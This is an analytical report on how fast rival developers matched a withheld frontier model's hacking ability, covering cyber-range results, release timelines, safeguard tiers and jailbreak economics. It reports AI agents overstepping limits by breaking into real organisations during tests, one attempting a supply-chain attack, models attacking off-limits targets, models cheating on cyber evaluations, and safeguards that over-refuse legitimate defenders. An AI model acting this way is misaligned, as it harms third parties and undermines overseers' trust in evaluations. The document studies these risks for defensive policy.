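In July AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compared the Chinese model Kimi K3 with the leading American closed models. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the leading American models averaged 28.5 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones. That is 6.5 more than Mythos Preview in April, a slightly bigger rise than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

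The institutes also used ExploitBench, a benchmark that grades how much control an exploit gives the attacker. At the highest level, the attacker can run any code on the target. The Decoder reported that the leading American models averaged 76.2% and reached the highest level on 20 of 41 tasks, again with their safeguards switched off. These group averages show how far the American models were ahead of Kimi K3, but not whether Anthropic or OpenAI was ahead that month.

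TechInformed also reported that four publicly available closed models had completed The Last Ones in earlier tests, and that the best two had succeeded in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. Those two are again effectively tied, but the number of models is more informative. In early April only one model could complete this range, and Anthropic kept it from the public. By July four were on general sale, although with safeguards. For an attacker who wanted to take over a small, poorly defended network and could get past those safeguards, several substitutes for the withheld model became available within about three months.

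### Zero Energy

A test no longer separates the leading models once most of them can finish it. AISI therefore built harder ranges, in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on computer security. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. It represents the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, and is much better protected than The Last Ones. The designers planted a chain of weaknesses in The Last Ones but none in Zero Energy, so a model had to find a way in that they did not know about.

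AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reported that two OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an infrastructure fault cut its twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, never succeeded.

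A small sample is enough to distinguish the two models here. Even if AISI had given GPT-5.6 Sol only three attempts, equally capable models would produce a split as extreme as 12 out of 12 against 0 out of 3 about once in 455 cases. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 straight successes also suggest, at 95% confidence, that its true success rate on this range is at least about 74%.

Both Astra models always succeeded, so only time and cost separate them. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions a GPT-6.2 Astra run that succeeded in just over five hours, presumably one of its fastest.

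Several features of the test made the task easier than breaking into a well-run company. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards. A configuration error let the models start with more access to internal systems than the designers intended, though without login details. AISI described this as "a position of assumed compromise", as if an attacker had already got inside. It plans to correct the error in the next version. The network had automatic protection on its machines, but no security team or AI system to respond to alarms. One important Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation. There were no real users and no cloud services, which most organisations now depend on.

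These weaknesses limit what the result implies for real networks, but they matter less for the comparison among the three OpenAI models, provided all three started from the same position. AISI thinks the test may understate the models' abilities, since better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guiding the model could improve the results. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against reading the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he considered it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks by themselves.

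For a defender-first release, the most important limitation is that AISI tested only OpenAI's models. The abstract of AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names only three models, all from OpenAI, and AISI wrote that it expected to test other companies' leading models later. Mythos Preview was not in the test, although Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* took the evaluation to show that the Astra models were far more capable than Mythos Preview at finding attack paths. That may well be true, but Anthropic had released several models stronger than Mythos Preview since April.

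Earlier ties do not show how close the companies were in December. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, always succeeded. A rival whose best model resembled Sol would score zero, while one whose best model resembled Astra would probably score close to 100%. Two companies that were nearly level in July could therefore have had opposite results by December, or both could have been succeeding. If OpenAI was ahead, the defenders among its selected customers had a head start over anyone relying on a competitor, but if Anthropic had caught up, neither company could have protected that head start alone.

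### Benchmarks outside AISI

The security company Irregular, which also helped build AISI's harder narrow tasks, compared GPT-5.6 Sol with the newer GPT-6 Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports small differences on single skills. In vulnerability research and exploitation, Astra averaged 100% and Sol 85%. In simulated network attacks, Astra scored 100% and Sol 94%. In evasion (avoiding detection), Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%.

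These numbers, considered alongside Zero Energy, are a reason for caution about the spring comparisons. The two OpenAI models were 6 points apart on individual network-attack skills, but on AISI's range one always succeeded and the other always failed. A long intrusion can magnify a small advantage because the model has to get every essential step right. Similar scores for Anthropic and OpenAI models on narrow tasks could therefore hide a large difference in their ability to complete a whole attack.

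The evasion scores also matter for attackers. Zero Energy had no human responders, and the newer model had barely improved at hiding. Irregular judged that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but did not see it succeed against fully hardened targets.

Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model is rated Critical if it can, for example, develop working exploits for previously unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at High, and said before releasing GPT-6 Astra that it could not rule out a Critical rating for the new model. Other companies use different scales, so a Critical rating at OpenAI would not show which company is ahead.

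Public benchmarks could in principle show how close rival models are, since anyone with access can run several models on them. In practice, the best models soon score too close to the maximum for a benchmark to separate them. OpenAI claimed that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, where the leading American models had averaged 76.2% in July. The two figures come from different testers, who may have used different budgets and tools, so the 24-point difference cannot all be counted as progress.

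noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a post on a technology company's blog, points to two harder tests on which the same model did much worse. On a version of ExploitBench rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months, it scored 39.0%. On ExploitGym, a more difficult exploit benchmark, it scored 42.4%. noze concluded that the original ExploitBench had stopped measuring anything. Another likely reason for the drop is that a model may have met older vulnerabilities in its training data, while recent ones are new to it. Defenders care most about flaws nobody has reported yet, so the rebuilt version is the better guide. It also has enough room above 39% to show a rival's lead, if someone runs Anthropic's or Google's best model on it under the same conditions.

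Cheating makes such comparisons harder. AISI wrote in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that reaches the answer by an unintended shortcut gets credit for a skill it may not have. If one developer's models take shortcuts more often than another's, some of the gap between their scores comes from the shortcuts.

### Google, Meta and xAI

The comparisons so far involve only two American companies. At least three others have the money and staff to build leading closed models: Google, the social media company Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Whether they are close in hacking ability matters a great deal, because extra rivals shorten the expected wait for a substitute.

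AISI has published little about the hacking ability of Google, Meta or xAI models. In April its chart of results for The Last Ones showed nine models, all from Anthropic or OpenAI. Its list of posts up to late October includes evaluations devoted to the hacking ability of Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3, but none whose title names a model from Google, Meta or xAI. Lack of contact is unlikely to explain Google's absence, because AISI signed a new research agreement with Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, in December 2025.

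AISI may have tested such models without publishing the results, or it may have prioritized the models it expected to be strongest, which would be weak evidence that the other three were behind. But if hacking ability is a by-product of general progress, as AISI believes, any company whose general models are nearly as good as the best is probably not far behind in hacking either. A defender who plans only around Anthropic and OpenAI is assuming that the companies with the fewest published results are also the furthest behind in hacking.

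### Break-ins during tests

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents (models that carry out many steps by themselves) attacked real organisations during what their operators meant only as tests. These accidents provide some evidence about attacks on real systems, unlike the ranges, which have no real users or working businesses.

One of the targets was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face in July during a cyber evaluation. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, was not involved. OpenAI therefore had models that could break into a real technology firm before it had the one that solved Zero Energy.

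Anthropic had similar cases. The Anadolu Agency reported in July that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal Anthropic model had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Opus 4.7 had scored 48.6% on AISI's expert tasks, 20 points behind Mythos Preview. Some real targets are evidently weak enough to breach without the best model, so restricting that model's release does little to protect them.

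AISI's *Incident Report* describes an evaluation in which AISI gave agents a security challenge and access to the open internet. It ran the challenge 122 times, with seven models on two ranges. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI later published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they rely on.

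The incidents don't show which company's models are best at hacking. The number on record depends on how often a company runs such tests, whether it lets the agents reach the internet, whether it discloses what went wrong, and how inclined its agents are to leave their assigned task. A very capable model that stays within its limits would never appear in that record. But the break-ins do show that by July both Anthropic and OpenAI had models that could enter at least some real systems without a human guiding each step.

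The incidents also made it harder to find out how close the rivals were. After its own incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations to tighten internet access and add live monitoring. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that AISI could resume most of its evaluation work. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model yet, during the pause, when AISI, the main outside source of comparisons, was running fewer of the tests that could have shown whether any other developer had an equally capable model.

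## What rival developers released, when, and with what safeguards

Test results show how close the rivals were, but most attackers could use a rival's model only once it was on sale. The table lists the main releases of 2026, with the number of days from 7 April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

| Day | Date | Model | Developer | Who could use it | Cyber safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
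| 0 | 7 April | Mythos Preview | Anthropic | about 50 invited organisations | access by invitation |
| 1 | 8 April | Muse Spark | Meta | – | – |
| 7 | 14 April | GPT-5.4-Cyber | OpenAI | vetted security specialists | fewer refusals than GPT-5.4 |
| 16 | 23 April | GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | generally available | refused many cyber requests |
| 63 | 9 June | Fable 5 | Anthropic | generally available, except from 12 June to 1 July | an older model answered risky requests |
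| 63 | 9 June | Mythos 5 | Anthropic | Glasswing partners | lifted in some areas |
| 93 | 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | generally available | more refusals than GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| 125 | 10 August | GPT-5.6-Cyber | OpenAI | vetted defenders | fewer refusals than GPT-5.6 Sol |
| 127 | 12 August | Grok 4.6 | xAI | – | – |
| 147 | 1 September | Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | generally available | more blocks than in Fable 5.2 |
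| 149 | 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | some cybersecurity customers, then most paying customers | no help with writing exploits |
| 176 | 30 September | Gemini 4 Argon | Google | vetted defenders first | restricted access at first |
| 182 at the latest | by 6 October | Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | approved organisations and some individuals | depended on the user's tier |
| 212 | 5 November | GPT-6 Cyber | OpenAI | selected penetration testers and similar customers | access by application |
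| 216 | 9 November | Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | generally available | no exploits or penetration tests |
| 216 | 9 November | Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic | approved applicants | depended on the user's tier |
| 224 | 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | generally available | stricter than GPT-6 Astra |

Axios reported the debut of Muse Spark, and 9to5Mac reported the releases of Grok 4.6 and Fable 5.1. A dash means the information is unknown, not that a safeguard is missing.

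### From later access to narrower access

In April, Anthropic gave defenders a head start by delaying access for everyone else. By November, Anthropic and OpenAI were mostly releasing their models to everyone at once and restricting the hacking capabilities to approved users.

Anthropic made the change on day 63. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) presented Fable 5 as a Mythos-class model that was safe for general use. As with the later 5.2 versions, Mythos 5 was the same model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered Fable users' risky requests. The safeguards also covered biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model, and they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026).

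A week earlier, on 2 June, Anthropic had written that no developer it knew of had safeguards good enough for a general release of Mythos-level capabilities. That is compatible with the release of Fable 5, because Anthropic was writing about letting hundreds of thousands of organisations use those capabilities for defence, which would take safeguards that are both strong and precise. Fable 5's safeguards were strong but deliberately imprecise. They blocked a lot of harmless security work, so the public got the model's other abilities without most of its hacking ability.

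OpenAI still used a short waiting period in September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking ability. Some cybersecurity customers got the model two days later. Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reports that other paying customers were to follow, but not users of the free version or the cheapest plan. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the model could help with defensive tasks such as secure code review, but that OpenAI blocked it from writing exploits.

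OpenAI had dropped the waiting period by November. Subscribers to several ChatGPT plans and developers using the API got GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on launch day, according to Rojas's *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that both models reached the Critical level. The launch came eleven weeks after OpenAI first rated any model Critical. Sol, the lighter model, is meant for everyday work and costs $2 per million input tokens, a fifth of Fable 5's launch price.

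Google still staggered its release, giving Gemini 4 Argon to vetted defenders first (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*). When everyone gets a model on the same day, defenders are ahead only to the extent that safeguards keep attackers from using it fully.

### Two readings of day 16

This problem first arose with GPT-5.5. Willison noted that it was comparable to Mythos Preview in AISI's tests and already available to everyone. The security expert Schneier (2026) made the same observation two weeks later in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*. A natural conclusion is that the defenders' head start was over, though neither of them wrote this.

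On that reading, the Mythos Preview window closed on day 16, because a model with matching test scores was on sale with only filters to stop attackers from misusing it. Attackers can share a way around such filters, so the skill of the best attackers may matter more than that of the average one.

The window may instead have stayed open, because OpenAI was not selling the version that AISI had tested. AISI usually switched off at least some safeguards for its tests, whereas the public GPT-5.5 would often refuse a customer who asked for help with an attack. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models. If the models often refused defenders, they presumably often refused unskilled criminals too.

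For some tasks, defenders had hardly any head start. Schneier also linked to an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model did as well as Mythos Preview, although it needed more help from its user. An attacker willing to provide that help could have started looking for flaws before 23 April. The dispute over day 16 is about the harder work of turning flaws into exploits and carrying out whole intrusions, where the answer depends on how well the filters work.

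### How well the filters hold

Jailbreaks differ a great deal in what they give an attacker. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes three grades:

- A minor jailbreak gets an answer that was probably harmless anyway. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many such requests as a safety margin, and made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.
- A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour.
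- A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them.

A universal jailbreak would do the most to end the defenders' head start, because an intrusion takes many different skills and a narrower jailbreak would unlock only some of them. Anthropic reported that more than 1,000 hours of testing had not produced a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) put the total testing at thousands of hours and listed the US government, AISI and several private organisations among the testers. Anthropic still expected someone to find one eventually, and it aimed to make universal jailbreaks very expensive to produce and to detect their use quickly.

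Some support comes from outside the company. The security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly tried Fable 5 on real, authorized exploitation work. In Information Age's *Anthropic releases ‘Mythos-level’ chatbot to public*, he said the model handed every turn over to Opus 4.8, even in long agentic sessions. This is better evidence than a single-question test because a real attack is a long session. The same article quotes Charles Guillemet, technology chief at the security company Ledger, who expected the safeguards to fail against even a lazy adversary. He based this on the record of earlier models rather than a test of Fable 5.

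Safeguards have a poor record of resisting jailbreaks, though. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Newer models are not reliably better protected. Infobae, summarising OpenAI's safety documentation, reports that both GPT-6.2 models resisted attempts to bypass their rules less well than GPT-6 Astra in early tests, and that OpenAI then adjusted when the models refuse requests.

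Filters probably work better against long attacks than short ones. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, like the one on AISI's simulated company network, and a trick gets each step past the filter 95% of the time. If the steps are independent, the chance that all 32 get through on the first try is 19%. The attacker can retry a blocked step, but each block gives the developer another reason to look at the account.

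If a filter blocks 99% of attempts, an attacker who needs just one answer, such as a single exploit, has a 63% chance of getting it within 100 tries. The filter's protection against this kind of attacker depends on the developer monitoring for failed attempts and closing the account. Anthropic therefore required Fable customers to let it keep their data for 30 days, although it expected to lose business as a result.

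An attacker may also still get help from a request the filter blocks, because Fable 5 passes it to Opus 4.8, the next-best model, which has its own limits but is still capable.

On this evidence, the Mythos Preview window probably closed soon after day 16 for skilled groups that could find or buy a bypass, at least for tasks that need only a few good answers. It probably stayed open for unskilled attackers, and partly open for anyone who needed the model's help through a long intrusion. Nobody has published how many attackers are in each group, so a single closing date would be too precise. Later releases don't settle the date either, because none of the releases in the table whose safeguards are known gave the general public Mythos-level hacking ability without filters.

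### Why Fable 5 disappeared for 18 days

The best-documented dispute over safeguards began three days after Fable 5 went on sale. On 12 June the US government told Anthropic to keep Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. It used export controls, the rules on which technologies foreigners may receive. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this an escalation in their use in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

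Anthropic said the government's letter gave no details of its concern. The company later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Anthropic argued in its defence that rivals' models could do the same. In its tests, several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's older and smaller models. Anthropic ran these tests itself while it was trying to get its product back. On 12 June it described a demonstration that had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It did not mention the exploit code until its fuller account of 30 June.

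The government had reason to be cautious even if Anthropic was right about the individual flaws. A small bypass within three days of launch might have led to a larger one. The model behind the filters was the same as Mythos 5, which Anthropic described as better than any other at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

To end the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests. Tom's Hardware reported that CAISI, the American testing centre, reviewed the safeguards before the Department of Commerce withdrew the controls on 30 June. Anthropic wrote that CAISI considered both the old and the new safeguards extremely strong. The controls had lasted 18 days, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Some American organisations had regained Mythos 5 a few days earlier, but Anthropic was still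 negotiating access for its other Glasswing partners.

If Anthropic's tests were sound, the suspension did little to hinder attackers, who could get the same help from GPT-5.5 while Fable 5 was unavailable. But it cut off the selected defenders' access to Mythos 5, though they could presumably go back to Mythos Preview, since the order did not cover Anthropic's other models. A government order to remove one company's model is limited in the same way as a company's decision to withhold its own, because rivals can keep selling theirs.

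The episode also led Anthropic to propose, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, a common way to score jailbreaks. The draft has four criteria: how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many offensive tasks it works for, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others can find it. Under the first criterion, once a rival's public model performs a task freely, a jailbreak that unlocks the same task counts as less serious, however harmful the task is. This makes sense for judging a single incident, because the jailbreak adds little, but it also means that each permissive release lowers the standard for other developers' safeguards.

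### Which company lets the most through

An attacker can try every provider and needs to get past the safeguards of only one. If four providers' safeguards each have an independent 90% chance of stopping an attacker, the chance that all four do is only 66%. The least restrictive provider of a sufficiently capable model therefore matters more than the average one.

By November, Anthropic and OpenAI had arrived at similar systems of access:

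| User | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Any customer | code review, finding flaws in one's own source code, patching known flaws | secure code review and other defensive tasks |
| Verified defender | Defense Access, for work such as malware analysis; some individuals qualify | Daybreak Blue, with early access to Astra; open to some individuals |
| Penetration tester | Red Team Access; organisations only | Daybreak Red; approved customers only |
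| Tester or defender of critical systems | Specialized Access; joint review with the US government | a separate group within Daybreak Red |

Anthropic takes longer to review applications for broader permissions. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that Anthropic aims to answer applications for Defense Access within a few days, while reviews for Red Team Access may take weeks. Even Red Team users cannot deploy ransomware or test high-risk safety systems. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* adds that all three tiers include Mythos 5.1, so the tier determines which requests the model will answer and no longer determines which model a member gets. OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Cyber to a selected group within Daybreak Red. By default, it accepts API requests for the model only from networks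 it has approved.

Anthropic tested its tiers with Claude Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, a set of ten multi-stage hacking challenges, making five attempts at each:

| Access | Attempts blocked at some point | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 of 50 | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 of 50 | 34 |

With no safeguards, the model succeeded 67.6% of the time, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026). Red Team users, at 68%, therefore got practically its full ability. The filters would hardly matter against an impostor who obtained that tier, so the defenders' lead depends on identity checks, monitoring and how well approved firms guard their accounts. The zero in the top row suggests that the safeguards stop plain requests. It is weaker evidence that they stop disguised ones, because the benchmark measures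 whether a model can carry out operations, not how well users can hide their purpose.

As a further safeguard, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to attack only the targets that a researcher has authorised. It tested this by placing easy but off-limits targets around a difficult task. Riley reports that the model attacked one of them in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. The training should reduce accidents like the break-in at Hugging Face, but it doesn't protect against a user who lies about which systems he has permission to attack.

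In June, OpenAI was probably more permissive than Anthropic, at least for finding flaws. Anthropic found that other public models could, without any bypass, discover the vulnerabilities in the first demonstration it saw, and it named GPT-5.5 as having the same level of ability. Anthropic had an interest in making that comparison, but it is consistent with the unusually large safety margin the company had chosen for Fable 5.

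Which developer limits security work more strictly may have changed in November. Fable 5.2 produced about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing, according to Help Net Security, though Anthropic said the safeguards were just as robust. Eight days later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 with stricter defaults. It acknowledged that these would get in the way of some legitimate research and that the new models were less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026) also reported the likely effect on security testing.

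But a model can refuse more requests and still be easier to trick. GPT-6.2 refused more than its predecessor but was easier to bypass in those early tests. The number of blocked requests mainly measures how much a model inconveniences honest defenders. To find the provider most useful to attackers, someone would have to run the same bypass attempts against every model each company still sells, including older ones.

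Meta's and xAI's safeguards are harder to assess. AISI's list of publications up to late October has no title about the safeguards or hacking ability of either company's models, which is weak evidence in any direction. Muse Spark and Grok may have strict filters, or they may have loose filters but be too weak at hacking to replace Mythos Preview. A model from either company that is both strong at hacking and loosely guarded would hurt defenders by undoing the care that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have taken. Defenders can't rule out such a model by looking only at those three companies.

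### What forecasters expected

Within days of the Mythos Preview announcement, an Anthropic co-founder warned at a conference in April that other powerful hacking models were coming soon. Semafor's *OpenAI unveils a rival to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) treated GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI presented that same week, as support for his prediction, though it was a variant of an existing model and available only to vetted users. GPT-5.5, which came nine days later, was stronger evidence that he was right.

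On 2 June 2026, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. That period, from 2 December 2026 to 2 June 2027, has only just begun. According to AISI's tests, OpenAI already had such a model 40 days before the forecast. Google probably has one now, judging by its decision to restrict Gemini 4 Argon to defenders at first, though this is weaker evidence than a test result. Whether Meta and xAI have one is unknown. Most people wouldn't call two American rivals "many", so the forecast could still turn out right or wrong. Anthropic also warned that these companies could release their models without safeguards against misuse, but OpenAI and Google have not done so.

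On 23 June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that models specialised for cyber attacks were only months away (Fadilpašić, 2026, *'Act now'*). If this meant that such models would soon exist, the warning came late. GPT-5.4-Cyber, which had additional training for security work, was already ten weeks old, and Mythos Preview could write exploits without any special training. If it meant that more powerful models were coming, it was a good prediction, because OpenAI released its first Critical model 72 days later. If it meant that attackers would soon have such models, the release dates cannot confirm it, since OpenAI gave its specialised versions only to customers it had vetted.

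Both June forecasts either gave the fastest rival too much time or left it out. Anthropic's forecast estimated when many companies would have caught up, which is useful for judging how common such models will become. It is a poor guide to how long a head start will last, because a single release can end one. A defender who planned in June on having "6 to 12 months" would have been using a date that OpenAI had already beaten, and would have depended on OpenAI's filters for protection until then.

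## Chinese developers and their distance from the frontier

The least restrictive provider of a capable model may well be Chinese. Several Chinese developers offer models that trail the best American ones by months rather than years, and they are not bound by any promise Anthropic or OpenAI makes. Some publish their weights, while others offer their strongest models only through their own service. This difference affects what attackers can do with a model and how well outsiders can test it.

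### Who publishes weights and who keeps them

DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (maker of the Kimi models) and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu, maker of the GLM models) publish weights. Alibaba, the e-commerce group, does so mainly for its smaller Qwen models. The Decoder's *Alibaba launches Qwen3-Max, its largest and most capable AI model to date* describes a 2025 flagship that developers could reach only through Alibaba's chat service and API. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* reports that several later flagships stayed closed too, while Alibaba released the weights of smaller models. Alibaba also kept Qwen4-Max closed in November 2026 and promised to publish only smaller versions, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*.

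ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, also sells its main Doubao Seed models as a hosted service. Baidu, by contrast, has moved from closed models to published weights, as Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* notes.

As with GPT-5.5, the provider of a hosted Chinese model can monitor use and cut customers off. But Alibaba makes those decisions under Chinese law and takes no part in the American programmes for defenders. An American company that suspects an attacker of using Qwen can't count on Alibaba to share its records. The attacker doesn't have to be in China, either. Exame's *Alibaba lança Qwen4-Max, nova IA que interpreta imagens e vídeos* (2026) lists the United States, Germany and Japan among the places where Alibaba offers the model, and gives a price of $1.50 per million input tokens on the service Alibaba runs from Singapore.

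### Kimi K3, first hosted and then open

Moonshot began hosting Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Under that plan, Moonshot would control access to the model for up to eleven days.

This was a staged release, but it gave defenders no head start, because attackers could buy access to the hosted model on the same day as defenders. Moonshot also did not use its control over the hosted model to block hacking. When UK AISI and CAISI tested it, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks on simulated networks.

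The two institutes ran only a selection of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. These are the results, with the older GLM-5.2 for comparison:

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in The Last Ones (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76.2% |
| ExploitBench tasks on which the model could run any code on the target (of 41) | – | 0 | 20 |

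Kimi K3 also completed the whole simulated network in 1 of 10 attempts. That result is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%, so it shows that the model can complete the network but reveals little about how often it would. If the true rate is 10%, an attacker who tries ten times on an unmonitored network has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

Kimi K3 was much further from being a substitute at writing exploits, the skill that had led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview. It never reached the highest level on ExploitBench. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports similarly mixed results. Kimi K3 kept track of long attacks far better than GLM-5.2, but it produced no verified solution on a much harder set of challenges.

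Kimi K3's weights are public, but the model is too large to run on an ordinary laptop. It has at least two trillion parameters, which take up about a terabyte of memory even at half a byte each. Commey counts an attacker as having access to a model like this only when the attacker also has the hardware to run it. Anyone with enough money can rent that hardware or use another company that hosts the model.

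### Four to seven months

In July 2026, AISI estimated that the leading open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. It based the estimate on two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 (released in June) and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI matched each with the earlier closed model that performed most like it and counted the months between their release dates.

It used 70 narrow tasks with five attempts each, and ten attempts at The Last Ones. The results were less uniform than the headline range suggests:

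| Open-weight model | Test | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | more than 7 months |

The lag in the last row falls outside the published range. Sonnet 4.5 came out seven months before DeepSeek V4-Pro and was not among the best hacking models even then, so DeepSeek's lag on whole intrusions was longer than seven months. AISI gave its cyber range results less weight because it has far fewer cyber ranges than narrow tasks. It also could not tell whether a model had stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it could not sustain a long task.

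The lag behind the frontier had shrunk from the 6 to 10 months that AISI measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI warned that open models might not match the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as quickly, because GLM-5.2 had matched a model from before that jump.

Lower prices partly make up for the lag. At the developers' advertised prices, a full attempt at the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the cost of one with Opus. The extra attempts help only with steps that the model sometimes gets right.

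### How the American institute measures the lag

CAISI, the American testing centre, estimates a model's cyber ability from its results on several benchmarks together, with a method from educational testing called item response theory. Each model gets an ability *a* and each task a difficulty *d*, and the chance that the model solves the task is

1 / (1 + e^(−(*a* − *d*)))

CAISI fits these numbers to the observed successes and failures, then scales them so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success. If one model has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task, a model 400 points stronger has odds of ten to one, or a 91% chance.

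By this method, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) places the model's cyber ability close to that of Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier. AISI found the same lag on its narrow tasks, and the two institutes used different tests. The benchmark scores behind CAISI's estimate show a clear distance from the best models of the time:

| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive (difficult capture-the-flag tasks) |
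|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |

The method gives each model a single number, so it hides differences between skills. A model that finds flaws well but exploits them badly gets a middling score. CAISI's estimate for Kimi K3 is even less certain because it is based only on ExploitBench.

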